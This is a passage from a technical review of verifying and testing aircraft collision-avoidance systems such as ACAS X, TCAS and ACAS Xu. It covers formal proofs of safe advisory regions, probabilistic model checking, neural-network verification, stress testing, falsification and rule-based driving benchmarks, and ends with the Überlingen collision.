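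Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, showed that a better-optimised table can be less safe. They rebuilt an early published version of the table with the same costs, but made its grid of altitudes and vertical rates at least twice as fine. The new tables had a lower total expected cost, but they issued significantly fewer alerts and had a significantly higher probability of a near collision. The finer grid gave the optimiser more precise information, which it used to reduce the expected cost by alerting less.

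They also found a possible loophole. Switching directly from a climb advisory to a descend advisory incurs a penalty for the reversal. Cancelling the climb and advising a descent a second later can incur a smaller penalty, although the pilot still gets contradictory instructions. One of the sequences they generated did this. They suspect, but did not establish, that the penalties encourage such behaviour.

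### The region in which an advisory is safe

The table is too large to verify directly with methods for proving properties of continuous motion. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), part of the ACAS X programme, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore first worked out, without using the table, the positions and speeds from which each advisory is safe. They then compared the results with the table.

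In their model, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed, seen from above. The intruder's vertical rate is also constant, but the pilot of the equipped aircraft can change its vertical rate. The limits for a near collision are the usual 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more until the aircraft is climbing at least that fast.

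Suppose both aircraft are flying level and head-on, 8,000 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second. A climb of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, and a quarter of g is 8.04 feet per second squared. If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft reaches the advised rate after 3.1 seconds. From then on, its height gain after t seconds is at least

25t − 25²/(2 × 8.04) = 25t − 39 feet.

The intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally after 7,500/800 = 9.4 seconds. By then the aircraft has climbed at least 195 feet, and it keeps rising. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder is less than 95 feet above the aircraft's starting altitude, or anywhere below it. For any aircraft in level flight that reaches its advised climb rate v before a level intruder arrives, the condition is

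h < v·(r − 500)/r_v − v²/(2a) − 100,

where h is the intruder's relative altitude, r the distance, r_v the closing speed and a the pilot's acceleration.

An intruder 400 feet above is also outside the safe region. A pilot who climbed at exactly 1,500 feet per minute would pass well below it, but the advisory also allows a faster climb, which could cause a collision.

Pilot delay shrinks the region considerably. During the delay, the modelled pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction, up to a chosen limit. The following table shows the same encounter with this delay included.

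| Pilot's response | The climb advisory is safe if the intruder is |
|---|---|
| Climbs at once | less than 95 feet above |
| Stays level for 5 seconds, then climbs | more than 30 feet below |
| Accelerates downwards at a third of g for 3 seconds, then climbs | more than 190 feet below |

With a 5-second delay and an intruder at the same altitude, neither a climb nor a descent at 1,500 feet per minute is safe from this distance. The system would have to issue the advisory while the aircraft were still about 8,900 feet apart.

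The same calculation covers encounters that are not head-on. If the intruder's path relative to the aircraft would pass 300 feet to one side, it lies inside the 500-foot circle for √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet on either side of the closest point, so the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a radius of 400 feet.

### What the theorem prover checks

The proof has to cover motion that is continuous and decisions that come at separate moments. Jeannin and colleagues used differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems of this mixed kind, and the theorem prover KeYmaera. In simplified form, they proved

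C → [(advise; respond; fly)*] apart.

C is the safe-region condition for the first advisory. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means the three steps may repeat any number of times. In each repetition, the system keeps its advisory or issues another that meets the condition, the pilot picks any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft move according to the equations of motion.

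The proof depends on a property that holds throughout the encounter: if the pilot kept following the current advisory for ever, the aircraft would stay apart. A new advisory can replace the old one only if it has the same property. Issuing no advisory is safe if some advisory would still be safe one second later, even with the pilot's delay in responding.

The researchers stated each safe region in two ways. One version refers to every future moment, which makes the safety proof easier. The other is a set of inequalities like the one above, which a computer can evaluate without simulating the flight. They proved that the two are equivalent. In principle, software can derive the second from the first, but with 18 variables this would take unreasonably long, so they worked out the inequalities by hand.

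### Checking the table

Jeannin and colleagues' first comparison used a July 2014 version called run 12. They checked 4,461,600 head-on states in which no advisory was in force. The table's advisory failed the condition in 44,306 of them, or 1.0% (the paper prints 1.2%). No advisory could have met the condition in 11,524 of these states, but a different advisory would have met it in the other 32,782.

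*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) extended the check to all 648.6 billion grid points of the next version, run 13. A point counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition and another advisory met it. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples.

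The remaining 97.7% includes points from which no advisory was safe, so not all of those points were provably safe. The 2.3% may also understate the problem. A 2016 follow-up paper reports similar numbers of counterexamples but restricts this check to about 196 billion points where no advisory was in force, and the counterexamples make up nearly 8% of those. Neither percentage is a probability of collision, because the check counts every grid point equally, however rarely aircraft reach it.

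In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate. They are closing at 180 feet per second and will pass in about 22 seconds. If neither pilot manoeuvres, they reach the same altitude while still over 1,800 feet apart, and the aircraft passes about 1,020 feet above the intruder.

The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot complies at once, the aircraft levels off 155 feet above its starting altitude. When the intruder passes, it has descended to 89 feet above that same altitude, so the two are only 66 feet apart vertically. Following the advisory therefore causes a near collision unless a later advisory corrects it.

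The researchers traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would pass, and the developers began improving them. They also used the counterexamples to build stress tests for the complete system. Simulation had independently revealed some of the same behaviour, including another case in which "do not climb" led to a near collision. The proofs therefore partly confirmed the test results, but they also produced difficult cases far faster than experts could have by examining encounters one at a time.

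Even checking every grid point does not cover the states between them. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring entries, so it can choose an advisory that is not the best at any of them. In an invented example with two neighbouring points, climbing has a penalty of 0 at the first and 10 at the second, descending has 10 and 0, and levelling off has 4 at both. Levelling off never has the lowest penalty at a grid point. Halfway between the points, climbing and descending each have a penalty of 5 and levelling off has 4, so ACAS X would advise levelling off there. A check of the grid points alone would not show whether that advice was safe.

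Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers of ACAS X three ways to build the safe regions into the system. The optimisation could give advisories outside the regions a prohibitive penalty, a final check could replace those advisories in flight, or the software could add a penalty to them when it reads the table. They thought the final check had the strongest theoretical guarantee, although it needs an extra component. The check would be an override of the kind described earlier.

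### Advisories that a later one can correct

ACAS X engineers objected that the condition was too strict for a system that deliberately starts with mild advisories. An advisory such as "do not climb" may be unsafe to follow indefinitely but reasonable for the next few seconds.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) define an advisory as "safeable" if it is already safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. For a climb advisory, they calculate the lowest and highest positions the aircraft could reach before the pilot starts following a second advisory. The first advisory is safeable if either the strongest climb from the lowest position or the strongest descent from the highest position is certain to avoid the intruder.

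Across 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, this reduced the counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million. The whole comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

In one of the remaining cases, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, and closing at only 90 feet per second. The pilot responds to the first advisory after 5 seconds and to the second after 7. The table advises the aircraft, which is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, to maintain its descent. The strongest descent available is 2,500 feet per minute, and the extra 500 is too little to help. By then it is too late to climb. An immediate advisory to climb would have kept the aircraft apart.

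These cases deserve more attention than the original billions, but some may still be false alarms because the condition fixes the second advisory in advance, whereas ACAS X can choose it after observing the pilot's response. Meeting the condition guarantees safety within the model, but failing it does not prove that a collision can happen.

### When the intruder also acts

All these results assume that the intruder flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who make independent decisions. It proves that the pilot of the equipped aircraft has a winning strategy, meaning a way of responding that avoids a near collision whatever the intruder does within set limits.

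In the simplest game, the intruder may accelerate vertically at up to c and may change its acceleration at any time. ACAS X measures an intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the pilot has to allow for any acceleration up to c. The pilot's strategy is to accelerate at g/4 + c until the aircraft is separating from the intruder at the required rate, and then at c. The relative motion is then at least as favourable as it would be against an intruder that does not manoeuvre, so the original safe region still applies.

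The game theorem is broader than the earlier one in one respect, but it shows only that a suitable response exists, whereas the earlier theorem covers every response that complies with the advisory. If c is an eighth of g, the pilot must accelerate at three-eighths of g instead of the quarter that ACAS X assumes. Accelerating at an eighth of g for another 20 seconds would add about 4,800 feet per minute to the climb rate, although the strongest advisory requires only 2,500. The model limits acceleration but not climb rate, so a real aircraft may be unable to follow the strategy in a long encounter. Cleaveland and colleagues also prove versions in which the intruder changes the horizontal closing speed or the pilot receives a series of advisories.

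### Calculating the probability of failure

A safe region shows whether a near collision is possible in the model, but not how likely one is. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used probabilistic model checking to calculate that probability. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, ordinary model checking explores every execution of a discrete model and either confirms a property or returns a counterexample. The probabilistic form also adds up the probabilities of the executions that violate the property.

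From the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision was 6.92 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded immediately, it was 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. In this model, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first climb or descend advisory has a one in six chance of starting to respond each second. About 16% of pilots would therefore not have responded after 10 seconds, and most of the calculated risk comes from such delays.

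Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also found states in which a near collision was likely but the table gave no advisory. This happened when two aircraft in level flight were less than 100 feet apart vertically and about to pass, and they attribute it to the costs. An advisory issued that late in an encounter still incurs its cost but may do little to reduce the risk. The probability of reaching such a state was at most 0.3% from any starting state.

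Their tool could also choose the weights. A designer sets targets for near collisions, alerts and reversals, and the program searches for weights that produce a table meeting all of them. In their tests it always found such weights or proved that none existed. At one finer grid setting, it cut the probability of a near collision by 14%, from 4.85 to 4.19 in 10,000, without increasing alerts or reversals. This seems better than guessing the weights and testing the result, because a target such as a maximum probability of collision has a meaning outside the formula.

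However, the calculated probabilities depend on the grid. For the original table, averaged over a range of starting states, the probability of a near collision was 4.85 in 10,000 on one grid and 2.90 on a finer one. A gridless simulation of 38.8 million encounters gave about 2.5. The coarser estimates were too high, which is the safer error, but the researchers point out that nothing guarantees this. The method also relies on much the same assumptions about pilots and intruders as the optimisation did, and each new table requires a new calculation. The safe regions do not depend on the table, so they remain valid when it changes.

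### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns, which makes its tables much larger. Even after engineers shrank the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it exceeded 2 gigabytes. A current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table in about a thousandth of the space.

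A network can give a wrong advisory between its training points, so researchers began to prove properties of the networks themselves. A typical property is that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn. A network verifier must prove this for every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated range.

The networks consist of simple units that output max(0, x), so each unit is either off or passes its input on. In a toy network with two units,

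y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the verifier must show that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the separate bounds gives only y ≤ 2, which is not enough. If the verifier treats positive and negative x separately, one unit is off in each case and y is at most 1, which proves the property. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so the number of cases could grow exponentially. Practical verifiers use bounds to rule out most of them.

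The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gave each verifier 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on these networks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) used the same checks and limit. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a method that calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network violates a property. When violations are rare, these bounds are more informative than a result that says only that the property fails.

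### From a network's output to a flight

Each of these checks covers a single output of the network, but an aircraft receives a new advisory every second. Suppose a network alternates between "turn left" and "turn right" as an intruder approaches head-on. Every output satisfies the property that the network must advise a turn, but the aircraft flies almost straight at the intruder.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together, which engineers call closed-loop verification. They started from all possible near collisions and worked backwards:

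1. Divide the near-collision states into small cells.
2. For each cell, calculate which states could have led to it one second earlier under each possible turn.
3. Round those states to a grid, run the networks on them and keep the ones where the networks really do advise that turn.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the path reaches a starting position more than 10 nautical miles from the intruder.

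If every path ends before reaching a starting position, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If one does reach a starting position, the researchers use a finer grid to check whether the original system also fails.

Bak and Tran found collisions even with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every advisory instantly and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They could prove the rounded version safe only for a narrower range of the aircraft's own speeds. The result applies to networks trained on an early prototype, so it does not show that the standardised ACAS Xu is unsafe. The collisions do, however, show that years of proofs about single outputs had not verified the system's main purpose, which is to prevent collisions.

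Closed-loop proofs have succeeded for simplified systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier researchers proved collision avoidance for HCAS and VCAS, two open-source systems modelled on ACAS X prototypes. The paper also cites a comparison of verification methods which concluded that no existing tool was both complete and able to handle large systems.

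Their own approach avoids much of the difficulty. They run the network on every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks these stored corrections before using the network. The networks got at least 97% of the points right, and the combined system agreed with the table at every point. It was nearly a thousand times smaller than the table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS. The full specifications of ACAS Xa and Xu cover up to 10,000 times as many states, so it is unclear whether the method will work at that scale.

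Christensen and colleagues call the outputs 100% correct, but this means only that they match the table. If the table advises "do not climb" where that leads to a near collision, the combined system will give the same advice. The guarantee also covers only the grid points. Other researchers verified agreement over continuous regions for an earlier design, but only for a single pair of aircraft speeds.

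### Are written rules easier to prove?

A single written rule is usually simple enough for a person to check. The distance rule for cars has a short proof by induction, and an engineer can read the rule and its assumptions on one page. The safe regions for ACAS X are also written rules of this kind. The researchers needed such a rule to compare the table with before they could say what it meant for the table to be safe.

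Large sets of rules are much harder to verify because the rules interact. Twenty true-or-false conditions have over a million combinations, and a proof has to cover every combination that can occur. According to Jeannin and colleagues, Lygeros and Lynch proved by hand a minimum vertical separation for TCAS. But they assumed that the system would eventually tell one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, which is a large part of what the rules have to achieve.

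Jeannin and colleagues compared only ACAS X against the safe regions, so their counterexamples don't show that the older rules were safer. The regions would work equally well for checking TCAS II. An optimised table even has an advantage, because a computer can check every entry with the same short formula. There is no such list of entries to check in a program with many branches and timers, whose decisions depend on what it did several seconds earlier.

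### What the proofs leave to testing

Each proof depends on assumptions that only tests, flight data or further proofs can support.

| Work | What it establishes | What it leaves to testing |
|---|---|---|
| Jeannin and colleagues | Advisories that meet the condition prevent near collisions | Sensor errors, manoeuvring intruders, several intruders, decisions between grid points, costs added in flight |
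| Cleaveland and colleagues | A safe response exists against an intruder with limited acceleration | Whether pilots respond that way, and whether the limits are realistic |
| Von Essen and Giannakopoulou | The probability of a near collision in a discrete model | The assumed behaviour of pilots and intruders, the effect of the grid, later versions |
| Verifiers of single networks | Every input in a stated range gives a permitted output | The flight that follows |
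| Bak and Tran | Collisions in the early networks, and safety with rounded inputs and restricted speeds | Sensor noise, pilot delay, manoeuvring intruders, moments between the one-second checks |
| Christensen and colleagues | Exact agreement with a table at its grid points | Whether the table is safe, and what happens between the points |

For airliners, the condition that may matter most in the safe-region theorem is that the pilot starts to comply with the advisory within the assumed delay. The theorem guarantees nothing if the pilot responds later or ignores the advisory.

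## Searching for failures in weighted and rule-based controllers

A simulator can include conditions that the proofs about ACAS X leave out, such as noisy sensors, several intruders and pilots who respond later than assumed, but each run covers only one case. Testers can estimate how often a system fails by choosing cases at random. They find failures much faster by searching for them, but then they usually cannot tell how common those failures are.

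### How many trials a failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A system with no failures in 1,000 trials may still fail up to three times in every 1,000. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours. The world's jet transport aircraft fly about 75 million hours a year (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*), so the whole fleet would need 40 years to fly that many. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

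Flight tests are far too small for this purpose. The developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests, and a clean record over 279 trials would only show that the failure rate is below about 1.1%. The scripts also always kept the aircraft safely apart. The team used the flights to check the simulators, collect pilots' reactions and find performance problems.

Simulation saves time by starting each run in an encounter. If aircraft meet at close range once in 1,000 hours, a target of one failure in a billion hours becomes one in a million encounters, which takes three million clean runs to demonstrate. The encounters come from a statistical model, which usually has one part that generates the starting positions and speeds together, so that, for example, higher aircraft tend to fly faster, and another that moves the aircraft forward step by step. If the model makes a dangerous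 type of encounter too rare, the estimated failure rate will be too low, however many runs there are.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs further by generating dangerous cases more often and giving each one less weight. Suppose one intruder in 10,000 makes a sudden climb, and 1% of those climbs end in a near collision, for an overall risk of one in a million. Testers can put the climb into half of 10,000 simulated encounters and count each resulting failure as 1/5,000 of a failure. They would expect 50 failures, which together count as 0.01 of a failure in 10,000 encounters, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need 50 million runs to produce as many failures.

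Testers may emphasise the wrong cases. If ordinary encounters carried another risk of one in a million, the 5,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate would be half the true figure. The cross-entropy method adjusts the emphasis over several rounds, using the failures found so far, but it can also miss a kind of failure that never appears in the early rounds.

### The likeliest path to a near collision

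Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X. Their search program controls the random events in the simulator, in this case how pilots fly when they have no advisory to follow. It tries to maximise

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if the run ends in a near collision,
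Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if it does not.

Here p is the probability of event xₜ in state sₜ, R is a fixed reward and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. The distance term steers the search towards near collisions, and the logarithms favour the more likely ones. For example, a failure that takes three events with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 scores higher than one that takes three events with probabilities of 0.2 each, because the first product is 0.025 and the second is 0.008.

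The program only sets the seed of the simulator's random number generator and doesn't need access to the system's internals, so Lee and colleagues could test ACAS X as compiled software. It found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison, random sampling with the same computing time found none. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the program then searched for the worst continuation, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

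In several of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued an advisory but before the pilot responded. The pilot then climbed towards the intruder. In some three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three followed the same vertical rate. The developers already knew of this rare problem, which also affects TCAS.

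A differential version of the search runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

| Search | Paths with a near collision | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

Comparing the number of encounters is fairer than comparing the number of paths, because one encounter can produce up to ten similar paths. The difference is consistent with the simulations that found ACAS X safer overall, but its size is a poor measure of relative risk because it also depends on how well the search works on each system.

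In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other, each with a vertical speed of over 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could comply. It then strengthened its advisories in the original directions, which brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues attribute some such failures to the later alerts that make ACAS X less disruptive.

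TCAS failed differently in one head-on encounter, issuing advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude and then reversing them. The pilots responded late each time, so the aircraft crossed three times and nearly collided at the third.

All these searches assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always complied with the first advisory after 5 seconds and with later ones after 3. They therefore could not find failures caused by sensor noise or by a pilot who ignores an advisory. When a search finds nothing, testers cannot tell whether the system is safe in that encounter or the search missed a failure.

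### Turning a requirement into a score

Falsification looks for any run that breaks a written requirement, whether or not the run is likely. The requirement is usually a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how measurements change over time. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this example for a simulated car:

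G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120).

G means "at every moment", so the car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The score, or robustness, is the smallest margin in that period:

ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 20 of (120 − speed(t)).

In one run the speed was as follows.

| Time (s) | Speed | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 8.3 | 82.5 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 119.6 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 81.5 | outside the period |

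The car's highest speed within the period came at 20 seconds and was 0.4 below the limit of 120, so the score is 0.4 and the car met the requirement. It exceeded 120 shortly afterwards, but the requirement no longer applied. With full throttle throughout, the car reached 120.2 at 20 seconds, giving a score of −0.2, and a negative score means a violation. The score shows how close the first run was to failing, which a pass-or-fail test would not, so the search can try slightly more throttle next.

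When both parts of a requirement must hold, the score is the smaller of the two margins, so units matter here too. Suppose the speed is 10 below its limit of 120 and the engine is 100 revolutions per minute below its limit of 5,000. The score is 10, so the search concentrates on speed, although the engine is proportionally much closer to its limit.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, to propose the inputs from the requirement, the signal names and the results of earlier runs. It outperformed the specialised search tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. On six, including the speed limit, its first attempt succeeded in all ten repetitions, because a language model can use the meaning of "throttle" to guess that full throttle will break a speed limit. Random sampling never broke the speed limit in ten repetitions of up to 1,500 simulations each.

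But on a neural network controller, the language model found a failure in only one of ten repetitions, while random sampling found one in all ten, after an average of 39 simulations. The language model found no failures for four other requirements, although it had only 100 simulations per repetition. These results support using such a model alongside other searches.

### Ranked objectives as the test

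A single requirement is too narrow for driving, where a car may have to break one rule to keep a more important one. The benchmark *ScenicRules*, published in February 2026, scores each run on 19 objectives in seven ranked groups. The default ranking puts avoiding collisions first and progress and comfort last. Testers can change it, for example to rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road for an ambulance.

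A rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. Four rules in strict order have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the first counts for more than breaking the other three together. Because each rule counts only as kept or broken, the weighted sum reproduces the strict ranking, but it also gives a scrape and a fatal crash the same score. Separate measures record how serious each violation was.

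The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from Californian collision reports. The researchers chose the common scenarios to represent a much larger set. For example, in scenes with two other vehicles and a pedestrian, 100 scenarios represent 3,232 combinations of manoeuvres and positions. Each omitted combination differs from a chosen one in at most two of seven features.

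The experiments covered a rule-based driver that follows a given path and a learned driver, with 30 variations of each scenario. The error value in the table is the weighted score, scaled so that 1 means every rule was broken.

| Scenarios | Runs with a violation, rule-based | Runs with a violation, learned | Mean error, rule-based | Mean error, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
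| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The rule-based driver did better than the learned one in common scenarios and worse in near-accidents. Both drivers were simple, so the result does not show that learning is generally better in emergencies. The percentages are not failure rates, because the program chose later variations to provoke violations and counted even minor breaches of any rule.

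The benchmark is more useful for showing how a driver fails. In one scenario, an oncoming car turned left across the tested car's path. The tested car failed to yield and hit it in one variation, and swerved off the road in another. These two failures would probably need different fixes.

### Testing a policy while training it

Searches for failures can also improve a controller. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, July 2026) presents a method that alternates between training and testing a neural network. Training makes random changes to the network and keeps moving in directions that improve its results on a list of scenarios. Testing uses statistical model checking, which runs random simulations until the results support a stated limit on the probability of failure. The method adds any failures to the list and repeats both steps until the network passes.

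The stated guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, the policy breaks a requirement in at most 1% of scenarios. For a single policy, this takes 459 random scenarios without a failure (ln(0.01)/ln(0.99), rounded up). Testing one policy after another gives bad ones more chances to pass by luck, so 459 would then be too few. Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000 successes in a row. A policy that fails 1% of the time would have only about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 trials, so many policies could be tested while keeping the 99% confidence.

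The guarantee depends on the simulator being accurate, on real scenarios following the assumed distribution and on the samples being random and independent. It also covers only runs of a fixed length. Curcio and colleagues call their policies "formally verified" and write that their simulated humanoid never falls, but the evidence supports only the 1% limit. A robot that started 100 runs a day could fail once a day and stay within that limit. Reducing the limit to one in a billion would take about 4.6 billion runs without a failure.

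The method still sets a higher standard than usual. The standard humanoid task gives a bonus for staying upright, so a policy can make up for falls with speed. Curcio and colleagues replaced the bonus with a constraint. They also ran the safety part of their test on 25 published policies trained by other methods for this and similar tasks, and 19 failed. Their humanoid policy took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, while the other methods took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor. Curcio and colleagues have not yet tested any of their policies on a physical robot.

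### Tests for weights

These methods work on any controller a simulator can run, but each design also needs tests for its own weak points. For a weighted controller, the first task is to check whether the tests exercise every weight. *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2019) does this by multiplying one weight at a time by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 10. If no test produces a different path, the tests do not cover that weight.

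When a person is near the robot arm described earlier, multiplying the safety weight by 0 or the throughput weight by 10 switches the arm's choice from the slow movement to the fast one, but multiplying the smoothness weight by any factor does not. A test with nobody nearby covers the smoothness weight, because multiplying it by 10 makes the arm choose the slow movement. In preliminary experiments on an industrial partner's planner, Laurent and colleagues found that more complicated scenarios covered more weights.

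Coverage shows that a weight affects at least one choice, but it doesn't show that the weight's value is right. Changing the weights slightly reveals which choices depend on fine tuning. For example, cutting the throughput weight by 10% is enough to make the arm choose the slow movement over the brisk, less safe one. A designer should know that such a small change affects the arm's safety near people.

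Context-dependent weights need four further tests:

- **Boundaries between contexts.** Testers can move a simulated person towards the arm a centimetre at a time and check that the arm never speeds up as the person gets closer. They should also combine contexts, such as a low battery in a storm.
- **Wrong classifications.** Testers can make the classifier report an empty zone for a tenth of a second, half a second and longer while someone approaches. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves at 1, half a second uses up 1.3 metres, which is the whole protective distance in the earlier example.
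- **Flickering.** If the weights change at 2 metres and a person stands exactly there, sensor noise can put each reading on either side at random. At ten readings a second, the arm would change profiles about five times a second. A separate release distance, such as 2.3 metres, prevents most of this, as it does for a backup, and testers should check it with realistic noise.
- **Score scales.** Changing a score's units and adjusting its weight to match should leave every choice the same. If a choice changes, some other part of the software probably still assumes the old units.

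Testers also need a way to judge the results. Laurent and colleagues point out that a car can drive badly without crashing, or crash despite making the best possible decision. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists counting only collisions the car could have avoided as one partial answer.

### Tests for rules

Suppose a robot arm has the following rules and applies the first one that matches:

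1. If a person is closer than 0.5 metres, stop.
2. If a person is 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and the gripper is empty, run at half speed.
3. If everyone is more than 1.5 metres away, run at full speed.
4. If a person is closer than 0.3 metres, move back.
5. If the gripper holds hot metal, keep moving.

The rules have a gap because none of them matches when someone is 1 metre away and the gripper holds a cold part. Rule 4 is unreachable because rule 1 always applies first. Rules 1 and 5 conflict when a person comes close to an arm holding hot metal. The order of the rules makes the arm stop, but the designers may never have considered that case.

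Random tests can miss such faults, so testers should choose values just below, at and just above each threshold. They should also record which rules take effect. If a rule never takes effect, it may be unreachable or the tests may be too narrow, and a logic solver can often show which. Testers can also use a solver to look for conflicts between rules. Nineteen rules make 171 pairs, but checking only pairs would miss conflicts that appear when three or more rules apply at once.

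The wording of a rule needs testing too. *ScenicRules* normally requires the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. When the researchers applied this requirement only to the car's centre, the two paths were ranked differently in 69 pairs. Agreement with human judgements fell only from 81% to 79%, so that score alone would hardly have revealed the change.

Thresholds can also go out of date. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS relies on assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that were appropriate in the 1990s. As traffic grew denser, TCAS issued more unnecessary alerts. Testers can detect this by running the same rules on recent traffic and checking whether each rule takes effect more or less often than before. Weights and encounter models also go out of date, so they need the same check.

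Changing one TCAS rule can have effects that are hard to predict, so a revision also needs to be compared with the previous version. The differential search suits this task because it looks directly for encounters in which only the new version fails.

### Tests for the combination

When an override supervises an optimiser, testers should measure how often the optimiser triggers it. If the override fails once in 10,000 activations and is triggered once in 1,000 hours, it fails about once in 10 million hours. If a new optimiser triggers it every hour, the same override fails about once in 10,000 hours. Testers therefore need to repeat the measurement whenever the optimiser changes.

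A low intervention count can be misleading. The drone with the unstable backup also recorded no interventions, because its trained controller never needed one. Testers should therefore force the handover to the backup from many states, especially those near the edge of the safe set, and include cases with worn brakes, delayed messages and a machine in the middle of a sharp manoeuvre. They should also test the return to the optimiser, where rapid switching can begin.

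Forced handovers make the 3/n rule much more practical to apply. Showing that a backup fails in fewer than one in 10,000 activations takes about 30,000 handovers without a failure, which a simulator can run quickly. However, the handovers must resemble those that occur in use, and the figure doesn't cover emergencies in which the monitor fails to activate the backup. Testers can look for those by using the falsification score to search for runs in which the machine leaves the safe set without triggering the monitor.

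Zheng and colleagues propose feeding such counterexamples back into the formal models and using the verified constraints to decide what to test next. This would help with faults that tests can reproduce. But if both the simulator and the proof assume that the brakes always reach 5 m/s², neither will show what happens on a wet road.

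## Accidents and operating experience

When designers and testers share a wrong assumption, an accident may be the first thing to reveal it. TCAS II's designers assumed that if the system told one crew to climb and another to descend, both would comply. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew did not follow its TCAS instruction.

### Überlingen and the missing reversal

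One crew received a TCAS advisory to climb, but the air traffic controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The other crew followed their TCAS advisory to descend, and the two aircraft collided. TCAS's rules did not allow it to reverse the second crew's advisory to a climb. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS would have prevented the collision if it had detected that the first crew was not complying and made that reversal.

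Engineers later changed the rules for this situation in version 7.1 of TCAS II, which can detect that one aircraft is moving against its advisory and reverse the other aircraft's advisory. This version took nearly six years to develop and validate, and it has spread slowly. The airliner in the 2025 Washington collision still had version 7.0.

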